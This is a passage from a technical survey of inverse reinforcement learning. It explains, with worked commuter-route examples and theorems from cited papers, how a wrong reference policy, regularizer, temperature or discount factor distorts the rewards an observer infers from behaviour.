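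Take the original log of 80 mornings on the bridge and 20 in the old town, with λ = 5 minutes. Someone might insist that the old town is really 10 minutes better. The log is consistent with this if the default sends the commuter over the bridge 97% of the time. The same trick works for any reward function in any decision process. Given r, we can solve for values such that

ρ(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(−(Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

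adds up to one in each state, and the resulting ρ makes the observed policy optimal. If the observer allows any default, the log therefore rules out no reward function at all. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat the reference policy as given, and they note that demonstrations alone do not separate it from the reward without further assumptions.

Their method also shows the error for continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle. It uses the slope of log π with respect to the action, which equals the slope of log ρ plus 1/λ times the slope of Q. The slope of log ρ is zero when ρ is uniform, so an observer who assumes a uniform reference attributes the whole slope of log π to the reward.

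Suppose a driver's ideal speed is 70 km/h, and driving at x km/h is as bad for the driver as losing (x − 70)²/200 minutes. The driver's habitual speeds, which serve as the reference policy, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km/h and a standard deviation of 10. At a temperature of 1 minute, the driver's most common speed is 60 km/h, and an observer who assumes a uniform reference takes this to be the ideal. At a temperature of 4 minutes the inferred ideal falls to 54 km/h, and at 0.25 minutes it rises to 66.

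The problem is easier when the reference policy is known. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the formula behind direct preference optimization, a method of training language models on comparisons between responses. In this formula, the implicit reward of a response is λ log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when we compare two responses. The reference ρ is usually an earlier version of the model, so developers can compute its probabilities. But according to the paper, the implicit reward changes as training changes the policy, so the formula does not mean that training maximizes one fixed reward.

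### Listing an action twice

Assuming a uniform default does not avoid this problem, because what counts as uniform depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the observer's map lists the road through the old town as two lanes, and the commuter uses each lane on 10 mornings and the bridge on 80. With λ = 5 minutes, the observer infers that the bridge beats either lane by 5 log 8, or 10.4 minutes. With one entry for the old town, the inferred advantage was 6.9 minutes.

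The commuter's behavior and the roads are the same in both cases. The extra entry raised the old town's share of the uniform reference from one half to two thirds, which doubled its odds relative to the bridge. This added 5 log 2, or 3.5 minutes, to the bridge's inferred advantage. In general, listing an action m times lowers the inferred reward of each copy by λ log m relative to the other actions.

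Which list is right depends on how the commuter makes mistakes. The longer list is correct if a distracted commuter drifts into any of the three lanes at random, and the shorter list is correct if the commuter first picks a road and then takes whichever lane is clear.

Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem. Pitis gives a version in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%. If a person instead chooses evenly between the two meanings and then picks a phrasing at random, the distinct response appears half the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. An observer who treats all 11 as separate options infers that the distinct response is better by λ log 10, although the person is indifferent.

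*LESS is More* (2020) addresses the problem for robots that infer what people want from their movements. The options are whole trajectories, which can vary continuously, so many are nearly identical. For example, when a person guides a robot arm past a vase, there may be hundreds of slightly different paths on the left and only a few through a narrow gap on the right. If the person goes right half the time, a model that counts every path separately needs a large reward for the right side to explain it. In an earlier rule, a person first chooses an attribute, such as the side, and then an option that has it. The paper extends this rule to features with continuous values.

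Pitis recommends the nested logit, an econometric model that groups similar options into nests. The parameter βₖ governs choices within nest k, and μ governs choices between nests. If a nest holds m equally good options, its weight is m^(μ/βₖ) times that of a single option. When μ = βₖ, this is the Boltzmann-rational model, and the 10 paraphrases count as 10 separate options. As μ/βₖ approaches zero, they count as one. When the ratio is one half, they count as about 3.2 options and together receive 76% of the probability. The observer still has to decide which options to group and how strongly, which amounts to choosing a reference policy.

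Under the plain Shannon penalty, a later fork with two equally good branches is worth an extra λ log 2, as with the second fork in the old town. If the penalty is the divergence from a uniform choice at each junction, the same fork is worth nothing extra. The two penalties differ by λ log n(s), where n(s) is the number of actions in state s. We can ignore this difference if every state has the same number of actions, because it is then a constant. Otherwise, an observer who treats the two penalties as interchangeable adds or removes a reward for reaching junctions with many exits.

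### A recovery formula for any regularizer

A wrong reference policy is one way of getting the penalty wrong. To deal with others, we need to infer rewards under any regularizer. Jeon and colleagues prove that the following reward always makes the demonstrator's policy π optimal:

t(s,a) = Ω'(s,a) − Σ π(a'|s) Ω'(s,a') + Ω(π(·|s)).

The sum is over all actions a', and Ω'(s,a) is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the probability of action a, evaluated at π.

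Only the first term differs between actions in the same state, so it alone determines how their rewards compare. Moving a little probability from action b to action a increases value in proportion to Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) and increases the penalty in proportion to Ω'(s,a) − Ω'(s,b). If both actions have positive probability under the demonstrator's best policy, these two differences must be equal. The other two terms set the reward's level so that the demonstrator's expected reward equals the penalty.

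With t as the reward, the demonstrator's regularized total is zero. Jeon and colleagues show that any other policy's total is the negative of the discounted sum of its Bregman divergences from π. The Bregman divergence is the gap between the penalty at the other policy and the penalty's linear approximation at π. Because the penalty is strongly convex, this gap is positive unless the policies agree, so π is the only optimal policy.

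For the penalties used so far, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty | Recovered reward t(s,a) | Inferred difference in value between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | λ log π(a) | λ log(π(a)/π(b)) |
| Divergence from ρ | λ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) | λ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − λ log(π(b)/ρ(b)) |
| Tsallis, q = 2 and k = λ/2 | λπ(a) − (λ/2)(1 + Σ π(a')²) | λ(π(a) − π(b)) |

A Shannon observer infers preferences from ratios of probabilities, while a Tsallis observer with q = 2 infers them from differences. From the 80-to-20 log with λ = 5 minutes, the Shannon observer infers that the bridge is better by 6.9 minutes, and the Tsallis observer infers that it is better by 3.

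With only two roads, we can't tell from the commuter's log which observer is right, because either penalty can produce any split between the roads. Pitis makes the related point that, with two actions, any rule that depends only on their difference in value satisfies the condition that singles out the Boltzmann-rational model. Telling the models apart requires choices among three or more actions.

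### Shannon and Tsallis observers of the same behavior

For example, suppose three roads are worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0 minutes to a commuter with a Tsallis penalty, where q = 2 and λ = 1. Differences in probability must equal differences in value, and the probabilities must sum to one, so the commuter takes the roads with probabilities 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033.

A Shannon observer with the same λ infers reward differences from the logarithms of the probability ratios. The best road appears to beat the middle one by log 1.9, or 0.642 minutes, and the middle one to beat the worst by log 10, or 2.303 minutes. Both true differences are 0.3 minutes. The observer still ranks the three roads correctly because, under either regularizer, the marginal penalty on an action rises with its probability, so the more popular road always looks better.

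The ranking can be wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a fourth road crosses a drawbridge and is as good as the best road 70% of the time and as bad as the worst road the other 30%. Measured from the worst road, its true average value is 0.42 minutes, compared with 0.3 for the middle road. The Shannon observer values the drawbridge road at 0.7 × 2.944, or 2.061 minutes, and the middle road at 2.303, so it recommends the middle road. The commuter then loses an average of 0.12 minutes per trip.

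Other penalties would lead to different conclusions from the same three probabilities. The table adds Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 and an exponential penalty that Jeon and colleagues include in their experiments. Every penalty in the table has a strength of 1. The last column gives the chance of getting the best road that would make a gamble between the best and worst roads exactly as good as the middle road.

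| Assumed penalty | Best minus middle | Middle minus worst | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 2 (correct) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 50% |
| Shannon | 0.642 | 2.303 | 78% |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 0.475 | 3.745 | 89% |
| Exponential | 1.216 | 0.792 | 39% |

Changing the assumed temperature λ would multiply both differences by the same number and leave the last column unchanged. An observer who adjusts λ to compensate for a wrong regularizer can therefore correct one of the two differences but not both.

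The distortion reverses if the commuter has the Shannon penalty and the observer assumes Tsallis with q = 2. The commuter takes the three roads with probabilities 0.437, 0.324 and 0.240, and the observer infers differences of 0.113 and 0.084 minutes. The observer therefore ranks a gamble with a 45% chance of the best road above the middle road, although the gamble is actually worse.

A Tsallis observer with q = 2 and λ = 1 underestimates large differences most. Two probabilities can't differ by more than one, so this observer never infers a difference of more than 1 minute between two roads that the commuter sometimes takes. If a Shannon commuter chooses between two roads that differ by 5 minutes, the observer infers a difference of 0.987 minutes. If they differ by 10 minutes, the observer infers 0.9999.

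The inferred difference between two actions can also depend on which other actions are available. Under the Shannon penalty, the ratio of the two actions' probabilities is the same whatever the other options are. Pitis tests this across the Tsallis family by fixing the values of two actions and drawing the other actions' values at random 500 times, and finds that the log ratio stays constant only under Shannon entropy.

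If the three-road commuter gains a second road exactly as good as the best one, the choice probabilities become 0.433 for each of the two best roads, 0.133 for the middle road and zero for the worst. A Shannon observer then infers that a best road beats the middle one by 1.179 minutes, up from 0.642, although the true difference is still 0.3. Observing choices from several menus can therefore expose a wrong regularizer.

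Pitis derives the Boltzmann-rational policy and the Shannon bonus from axioms that include this independence from the menu. He offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people, so the derivation is a reason to build agents with this bonus but not a reason to assume that a human demonstrator has it.

In a longer journey, the regularizer also determines how much the commuter values later choices. With λ = 5 minutes, the second fork in the old town adds 3.5 minutes of value under Shannon entropy but 1.25 under Tsallis entropy with q = 2. An observer who assumes Shannon entropy for a Tsallis commuter therefore attributes 2.2 minutes too much of the old town's appeal to that fork, and infers that the road is 2.2 minutes slower than it is. This error adds to any error at the first fork.

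### Actions that the demonstrator never takes

Whether a demonstrator ever gives an action zero probability depends on the marginal penalty, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the action's probability π, as π approaches zero. Under the Shannon penalty, the marginal penalty λ(log π + 1) falls without limit. Giving any action with finite reward a small enough probability therefore lowers the penalty by more than it lowers expected reward, so the demonstrator keeps every action. Under the Tsallis penalty with q = 2, the marginal penalty λπ falls only to zero, so the demonstrator drops an action if its reward is low enough.

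Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect on inference with a one-state example in which two actions have rewards 0 and 2. With the Shannon penalty at λ = 1, the demonstrator takes the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, and the log of their ratio recovers the reward difference of 2.

They then replace the Shannon penalty with half the sum of the squared probabilities (half the squared 2-norm), which equals the Tsallis penalty with q = 2 and λ = 1, up to a constant. The demonstrator now takes the better action every time. The difference in marginal penalty between the two actions is 1, which is only a lower limit on the difference in their rewards. The demonstrator would behave the same way if the worse action were worth 1, 2 or 50 less, so even an observer with the correct penalty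 can't tell these rewards apart.

Their general theorem describes every reward that fits a given policy. Without other constraints, we start from the reward that the marginal costs imply, add any potential shaping, and then lower the reward of any action the demonstrator never takes by any amount. The last step never applies under the Shannon penalty, because the demonstrator takes every action with some probability. The guarantee of recovering the reward up to shaping therefore depends on the penalty being steep, meaning that its marginal cost is unbounded as an action's probability approaches zero. The Shannon penalty is steep, and so is the divergence from a reference policy that gives every action some probability. The 2-norm, Tsallis with q = 2 and the absence of any penalty are not.

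Unlike shaping, lowering the reward of an unused action can change the policy ordering when there are three actions, though it does not in the two-action example. If a commuter never takes two of three roads, we cannot tell from the log which of those two is worse, which matters to someone who has to close the best road.

Mistaking a sparse penalty for a Shannon penalty, or the reverse, distorts the inferred reward further. If the demonstrator's penalty is sparse and the observer assumes Shannon, the observer infers that an unused action is infinitely bad, because the logarithm of its zero probability is minus infinity. Observers usually avoid this by adding a small count to every action, but then the inferred reward depends on the number of observations. Suppose a commuter with a Tsallis penalty and λ = 5 minutes always takes the bridge. The old town might be only 5 minutes worse, but a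 Shannon observer who uses the same λ and adds 0.5 to each count infers a difference of 26.5 minutes after 100 mornings and 49.5 after 10,000, so more data increases the error.

If the demonstrator has the Shannon penalty and the observer assumes a sparse one, very bad actions appear rarely instead of never. The observer treats them all as about equally bad, as with the differences of 5 and 10 minutes. When an action doesn't appear in a short log, the observer infers only that it is worse than some threshold. This may be correct, but the observer learns little about how bad a disastrous action is.

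A zero can also come from the reference policy. If the commuter has never heard of a new tunnel, the reference policy gives it probability zero, and so does the commuter's policy, however fast the tunnel is. The log then contains no evidence about the tunnel's value. An observer who assumes a uniform reference and a Shannon penalty infers that the tunnel is terrible, when it may be the best route.

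An algorithm that appears to recover the rewards of unused actions may only be reproducing a convention. Jeon and colleagues tested their algorithm on a choice among four actions, with one demonstrator who used all four and another who chose them with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. For the second demonstrator, an unrestricted neural network failed to recover the rewards of the two unused actions because it had too few samples of them by the end of training. A network built around a probability distribution succeeded, but the target in this test was t, the reward from the recovery formula. Under Tsallis with q = 2 and λ = 1, t puts both unused actions exactly 1/3 below the third action, which is the highest reward they could have and still go unused. The demonstrator's own reward for either action could be far lower, and no network could learn that from the choices.

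A hidden constraint can have the same effect even if the penalty is Shannon and the demonstrator uses every action. In another example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour keep the values of 0 and 2 but cap the demonstrator's use of the better action at 75%. A commuter whose toll pass covers only three mornings in four faces this kind of limit. The demonstrator takes the better action 75% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know about the limit infers a difference of log 3, or 1.10, instead of 2. Even an observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

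### How much a steep regularizer helps

Steep penalties differ in how much evidence they produce about bad actions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) compares Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy at q = 1/2, which gives a steep penalty because the penalty's derivative is proportional to −1/√π. When two actions differ in value by 10λ, a Shannon demonstrator takes the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, while a demonstrator with this Tsallis penalty takes it about once in 121. The Tsallis demonstrator therefore provides much more evidence about the worse action, but an observer who assumes Shannon entropy would infer a difference of 4.8λ instead of 10λ.

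The same contrast appears in their bounds on how well an inferred reward works in new environments. For a learner with demonstrations from two environments, they bound the loss in a third by a constant times the demonstrators' apparent suboptimality under the inferred reward. For Shannon entropy, the constant includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest possible reward. If R equals λ and γ is 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. For Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, the constant grows only with the cube of R/λ. Both are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether tighter ones exist.

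Without steepness, an inferred reward close to the true one still leads to good behavior, but a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal no longer has to be close to the true one, as the 2-norm example shows.

An appendix to the same paper covers demonstrators who do not behave exactly as the model assumes. If each demonstrator's regularized return is within ε of the model's prediction under every reward, the suboptimality in these bounds increases by 2Kε, where K is the number of demonstrators. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, and the constant in the bound multiplies it too. Under the Shannon penalty, even a small departure from the model can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

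## Theorems on which behavior models tolerate which errors

Each derivation so far starts from a particular error and works out the reward an observer would infer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) instead starts from the observer's behavior model and finds every kind of demonstrator whose preferences the observer would still recover.

They treat a behavior model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. A demonstrator with reward r follows the model g, so the observer sees the policy g(r). The observer assumes the model f and looks for a reward r' that would produce the same policy under f:

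f(r') = g(r).

The assumed behavior model f is misspecified if it differs from g, the model that actually produced the behavior. Many rewards r' usually satisfy f(r') = g(r), where r is the true reward, and f is robust to g if all of them are equivalent to r. Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they order all policies the same way.

The definition adds two conditions. The model f must be able to produce every policy that g produces, because otherwise the equation may have no solution, and the inferred reward then depends on the details of the algorithm. The observer must also infer a reward equivalent to the true one from demonstrators who follow f. This rules out cases where f produces the same policy for two very different rewards, but g happens never to produce that policy.

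### The key lemma

Let t be a rule that replaces every reward function with an equivalent one, for example by doubling it. Skalse and Abate prove that if f meets the condition about its own demonstrators, it is robust to a different model g exactly when there is such a rule t with

g(r) = f(t(r))

for every reward r. In other words, the demonstrator must act as a follower of f would act if they had a different reward that expressed the same preferences.

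To prove this, suppose first that f is robust to g. For any r, the model f can produce the policy g(r), so some reward r' satisfies f(r') = g(r). Because f is robust to g, r' is equivalent to r, so we can define t(r) = r'.

Conversely, suppose that g(r) = f(t(r)) and the observer infers some r' with f(r') = g(r). Then f produces the same policy from r' as from t(r). Because any two rewards that produce the same policy under f are equivalent, r' is equivalent to t(r), which is equivalent to r.

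We can therefore find everything that f tolerates by listing the changes of reward that preserve the preferences we care about and applying f to the changed rewards. As described earlier, the changes that preserve the policy ordering are shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and shifts of reward between possible next states. The table gives the answers for the three standard models.

| Observer's model | Whose optimal policies the observer recovers | Whose policy ordering the observer recovers |
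|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational demonstrators at any temperature |
| MCE | Anyone who acts like an MCE demonstrator with some reward that has the same optimal policies | MCE demonstrators at any temperature |
| Optimality | Only demonstrators who take exactly the optimal actions | Nobody, except in trivial environments |

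Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards order policies differently but lead to the same behavior under the demonstrator's true model g, no assumed model f, correct or not, can recover the ordering from that behavior.

### Boltzmann-rational observers

Shaping and shifts between next states leave the Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and multiplying the reward by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying β by c. By the lemma, the observer recovers the ordering from Boltzmann-rational demonstrators at any temperature and from no other kind. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, as derived earlier, but by the theorem every other error produces a wrong ordering for at least one reward function.

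The constant c may differ from one reward function to another, so the demonstrator's temperature may depend on what the demonstrator wants. For example, a commuter might want to be on time on weekdays and to have a pleasant drive on Sundays. The commuter might choose carefully on weekdays, with a temperature of 2 minutes, and carelessly on Sundays, with a temperature of 10 minutes. An observer who assumes 5 minutes throughout still ranks the weekday policies correctly among themselves, and likewise the Sunday policies. But the inferred weekday preferences are 2.5 times too strong and the Sunday ones are half as strong as they should be, so the observer can't weigh a late arrival on Monday against a dull drive on Sunday.

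The temperature must be the same in every state. Otherwise each junction would have its own scale, as in the earlier example of the quiet junction and the busy roundabout.

Recovering only the optimal policies is much easier. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the most likely actions in each state are the best ones. If that inference is right in every state, the observer recovers the correct optimal policies, because a policy is optimal when it takes only the best actions. Skalse and Abate therefore require only that the demonstrator take every action with nonzero probability and that the most likely actions in each state be exactly those with the highest Q*.

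Many demonstrators meet this condition without being Boltzmann-rational at a single temperature. Examples are a commuter whose temperature in exp(βQ*) varies by junction and a group of Boltzmann-rational commuters who share one reward and one log. (In the earlier example of the hill and valley roads, a varying temperature did change the best route, but that driver followed the MCE model.)

Another example is a commuter who takes the better turn except on one morning in ten, when they choose at random. At a fork with two turns, this commuter takes the better one 95% of the time, whether it saves 1 minute or 20. An observer who assumes a temperature of 5 minutes infers a saving of 5 log 19, or 14.7 minutes, in both cases. The observer recommends the better turn at every fork but cannot tell which fork is worth fixing first.

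A commuter with a non-uniform default fails the condition however mild the habit, because it can still tip a close choice toward the worse action. A commuter who slightly favors one of two equally good roads also fails, because the observer infers that only the favored road is optimal. Acting on that mistake loses no reward, but the theorem still counts it as a failure.

The Boltzmann-rational model gives every action a positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never appears as having a low but positive probability, in which case the demonstrator wouldn't need to take every action. Treating unused actions this way may preserve the optimal policies, but as the Tsallis examples showed, it makes the inferred badness of an unused action depend on the length of the log.

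### MCE observers

The same argument applies to the MCE model, with λ in place of 1/β. An MCE observer therefore recovers the policy ordering if and only if the demonstrator is also MCE. The demonstrator can have any temperature, which may again depend on the reward function.

For the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, the lemma requires the demonstrator's policy to be the MCE policy of some reward with those optimal policies. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe these demonstrators, so they state no theorem for this case. The simple test for Boltzmann-rational observers doesn't work for MCE, because an MCE demonstrator can take a suboptimal action more often than the best one.

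### Confusing the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models

The smallest examples of this have two steps. Suppose action A earns 1 and leads to a state with a single option, while action B earns 0 and leads to a state with ten options. None of the later options earns anything. The demonstrator follows the MCE model with λ = 1 and no discounting, so the values of the two actions are

Q(A) = 1 + log 1 = 1 and Q(B) = 0 + log 10 ≈ 2.303.

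The demonstrator picks B with probability 10/(10 + e), or 0.786, although A is the better action.

A Boltzmann-rational observer who knows the correct temperature infers that B is better than A by log(0.786/0.214), or 1.303. The demonstrator takes the ten later options equally often, so the observer concludes that they are equally good and attributes the whole difference to B itself. Anyone who optimizes this inferred reward will always choose B and earn nothing. The inferred reward ranks all policies in the reverse of their true order, because a policy's true reward here is its probability of choosing A.

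Assuming a different temperature would only multiply the 1.303 by a positive number. The gap between the inferred and true differences is λ log 10, which increases with the temperature and the number of options. The demonstrator prefers B whenever λ is above 1/log 10, or 0.434. If λ is 0.25 and a Boltzmann-rational observer knows this, the observer correctly infers that A is better, but only by 0.42 instead of 1.

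The opposite mistake is just as serious. Suppose B earns 1 and A earns 0, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with λ = 1 picks B 73% of the time. An MCE observer expects the ten options to add 2.303 to B's appeal, so it infers from the 73% that A is better by 1.303. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if two models can produce the same set of policies, either each is robust to the other or neither is.

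### Optimality observers

An observer who assumes optimality infers that the actions the demonstrator takes in each state are optimal and all others are worse, regardless of how often the demonstrator takes each one. If the demonstrator's actions differ at all from the truly optimal ones, the observer infers the wrong optimal policies, so the optimality model tolerates no errors.

An observer cannot infer the policy ordering from behavior even if the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose a map has two possible turns at each of ten junctions, and the demonstrator can take one turn, the other, or both. This gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible observations, but there are infinitely many policy orderings. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where an observer who knows which actions are optimal knows the whole ordering.

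### Why the temperature is the exception

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models both tolerate an error in a single number, and Skalse and Abate argue that we should expect the same of many other models. On the map with ten junctions, it takes ten numbers to describe a policy, and also ten to describe a reward function, ignoring shaping. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change how it orders policies, so nine numbers are enough to describe an ordering. Describing a policy therefore takes one more number than describing an ordering, and this extra number can be the scale of the reward relative to the temperature.

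Skalse and Abate also show why a useful continuous model must depend on the scale of the reward. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. Suppose that multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the policy such a model gives. We can then shrink any reward toward zero without changing the policy. By continuity, this policy must be the one the model gives for a reward of zero, so the model predicts the same behavior for every reward.

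Skalse and Abate leave other regularizers to future work, but we can apply their lemma to any steep penalty λF. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the policy then determines the reward up to shaping, and multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c. An observer who assumes such a penalty therefore recovers the correct ordering if and only if the demonstrator acts as if they had the same F at some temperature. Because F includes the reference policy, assuming the wrong form or the wrong reference policy gives the wrong ordering for at least one reward function, unless the error is equivalent to a change of temperature.

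One such coincidence came up earlier, when the commuter's habit exactly matched how someone with the same reward and a temperature of κ would behave on the same roads. This commuter acts just like an MCE commuter with no habit and a temperature of λκ/(λ + κ). If λ and κ are both 5 minutes, that temperature is 2.5 minutes. The observer's mistake is equivalent to assuming the wrong temperature, so it doesn't harm the ordering.

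Penalties that aren't steep, such as Tsallis with q = 2, generally fail the condition about a model's own demonstrators, because even an observer with the correct penalty can't tell how bad the unused actions are. Under these definitions, the model therefore tolerates no errors in the ordering, not even a wrong temperature. This failure comes from the penalty itself, and a wrong temperature doesn't make the ambiguity any worse.

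### Measuring the error by STARC distance

Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a graded one, which requires every reward the observer might infer to be within a STARC distance ε of the true reward. Two unrelated rewards, which are at right angles after standardization, are √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models tolerate any wrong temperature even with ε = 0. Confusing the two models in the example above produces a distance of 1, the largest possible.

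A wrong regularizer can fall in between. In the earlier example of three roads worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0 minutes, an observer who assumed a Shannon penalty watched a commuter with a Tsallis penalty and inferred differences of 0.642 and 2.303 minutes, when both were really 0.3. To calculate the distance for this single choice, we subtract the average from each set of rewards, rescale both sets to unit length, and halve the distance between them. This gives 0.157, which is well short of 0.71 but was still enough to make the observer misjudge the drawbridge.

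The key lemma still holds for the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models if t may move each reward by up to ε. Skalse and Abate work out which changes this allows when ε is below 0.5. Apart from changes that preserve the ordering, t can alter the reward by up to sin(2 arcsin ε) times its length, measured after removing as much shaping as possible. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 19.9% of the length, so a demonstrator can depart from the model in any way that is equivalent to following it with a reward that far off. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this condition is hard to interpret because it describes the demonstrator's errors in terms of rewards, not behavior.

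The optimality model does no better under this measure. It tolerates no error below some positive distance that depends on the environment.

When error is measured by distance, a wrong model can also do better than the right one. Suppose two rewards are 2ε apart and lead to the same behavior under g. An observer who correctly assumes g might infer either reward, and so be wrong by 2ε. An observer who assumes some other model might infer a reward halfway between the two and be wrong by only ε. Skalse and Abate prove that this advantage can't exceed a factor of two.

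### Small changes in behavior

Skalse and Abate study when a nearly correct prediction of behavior leads to a nearly correct reward. They allow the demonstrator's policy to differ from the model's by up to δ, in any direction and for every reward. They prove that the error in the inferred reward stays within ε exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart under the model f. Otherwise, a change of at most δ could make a demonstrator with one reward behave as the model predicts for the other.

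No continuous model satisfies this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is, and the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are both continuous. The proof uses rewards close to zero. If the bridge saves a commuter 0.02 minutes and λ is 5 minutes, the commuter takes the bridge on 50.1% of mornings. If the old town saved 0.02 minutes instead, the commuter would take the bridge on 49.9% of mornings. The two rewards have opposite orderings and a STARC distance of 1, but the behavior they produce differs by only 0.2 percentage points.

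This commuter can lose only 0.02 minutes, but the distance is large because it measures losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The 50.1% depends on the size of the reward relative to the temperature, so the loss in minutes can also be much larger. A commuter who would save 5 minutes on the bridge but has a temperature of 1,250 minutes produces the same 50.1%, and loses 5 minutes a day if an observer gets the direction of the preference wrong.

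Skalse and Abate suggest excluding rewards close to zero, since few demonstrators are likely to have them. But they prove that the problem remains even if every reward has the same length, so setting a minimum length isn't enough. A long reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behavior, and the small remainder can point in either direction.

We can get a guarantee for the Boltzmann-rational or MCE model by limiting the reward's length after removing the shaping. We need a lower limit to exclude demonstrators who are almost indifferent and an upper limit to exclude those who almost never make mistakes. For example, suppose two roads are 50 and 100 minutes slower than the best one, and λ is 5 minutes. The commuter takes the 50-minute-slower road about once in 22,000 mornings and the other almost never. Changing the policy by less than 0.01 percentage points could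 swap the two roads' probabilities, which would put the inferred reward 0.5 away from the true one. With both limits, rewards more than ε apart always produce policies at least a certain distance apart, so each ε has a small enough δ. How small δ must be depends on the environment and the temperature.

For a commuter between these extremes, a small change in behavior has a small effect on the inferred saving. If the share of mornings on the bridge is 79% instead of 80%, the inferred saving at λ = 5 minutes is 6.6 minutes instead of 6.9. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan derive more favorable results for small errors, but many of these results assume strong log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether this assumption holds under typical circumstances.

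### Why a wrong discount factor is worse than a wrong temperature

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who has the right kind of model but the wrong discount factor. They prove that if shaping leaves the model's predicted behavior unchanged, there is no guarantee for any ε below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities if shifting reward between next states leaves the predicted behavior unchanged.

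This is because shaping works for only one discount factor. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the true one is 0.98. The observer can add a bonus of 1,000 minutes for arriving at the bridge, with a matching deduction for leaving, and the reward will still fit the log. But under the true discount factor, the bonus and deduction no longer cancel. Each arrival at the bridge adds 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98) = 10 minutes of value, which may be enough to change the best route. A larger bonus would cause a larger error.

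An MCE observer can avoid this by always choosing r'(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which fits the policy whatever the discount factor is. This reward has the right ordering only for someone who plans with the demonstrator's true discount factor. The model still fails under the theorem, which requires every reward that fits the logged behavior to be close to the true one.

### Infinite data, exact fit and worst cases

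These theorems describe what an observer infers from unlimited data when the inferred reward fits the policy exactly. A limit on the size of rewards can make an exact fit impossible. In the earlier example, the observer needed a saving of 18 minutes to fit the log but allowed at most 12. The definition of robustness requires that the observer's model be able to produce the demonstrator's policy. This model could not, so the theorem that a wrong temperature is harmless did not apply. A prior can also prevent an exact fit when the log is short.

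Skalse and Abate prove that, when the fit is exact, the guarantees for optimal policies and for the policy ordering don't depend on which of the fitting rewards an algorithm tends to pick. For STARC distance, the choice can matter, but only slightly when the rewards that fit a policy are all close together.

The guarantees are also worst-case, so a model can fail because of a single reward function. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter has a mild habit of taking the bridge, with default probabilities of 55% for the bridge and 45% for the old town. At a temperature of 5 minutes, the habit adds 5 log(0.55/0.45), or 1.0 minutes, to the bridge's apparent advantage. An observer who assumes no habit will recommend the wrong route only if the old town is better by less than a minute. Under the theorem, this habit counts the same as one that causes an error of an hour.

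Considering only some reward functions, such as those that depend on a few known features, can soften the worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model f is robust to another model g for all rewards, it is also robust to g on any restricted set, unless f and g are identical there. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g on the restricted set and, on the full set, recovers equivalent rewards from demonstrators who follow f. Then f is also robust on the full set to some model that agrees with g on the restricted set. With a restriction, the demonstrator therefore has to behave acceptably only for the rewards in the set, but no new kinds of behavior become acceptable.

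A restriction can remove the counterexamples behind a negative result. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount factor no longer prevents the observer from finding them.

A restriction can also turn a worst-case guarantee into a probabilistic one. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being sparse, that is, zero almost everywhere, and the algorithm chooses a sparse reward whenever one fits. If the model is robust on the set of sparse rewards, the observer infers a reward equivalent to the true one with a probability of at least 95%. This helps only if the observer has a good reason to believe that the true reward is in the set, and the demonstrations can't always provide one. In the example with actions A and B, the Boltzmann-rational observer's wrong reward is just as sparse as the true one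 and fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly.

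## Controlled experiments with a known reward or reference policy

A set of simulations appears to contradict the theorems showing that a wrong temperature is harmless. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave simulated people a known reward, had a learner infer it from their behavior, and found that a wrong temperature could badly distort the inferred reward. They use β, the inverse of the temperature, so a learner who overestimates β takes people to be more careful than they are. Many earlier methods left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a fixed value by rule of thumb.

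### Gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards

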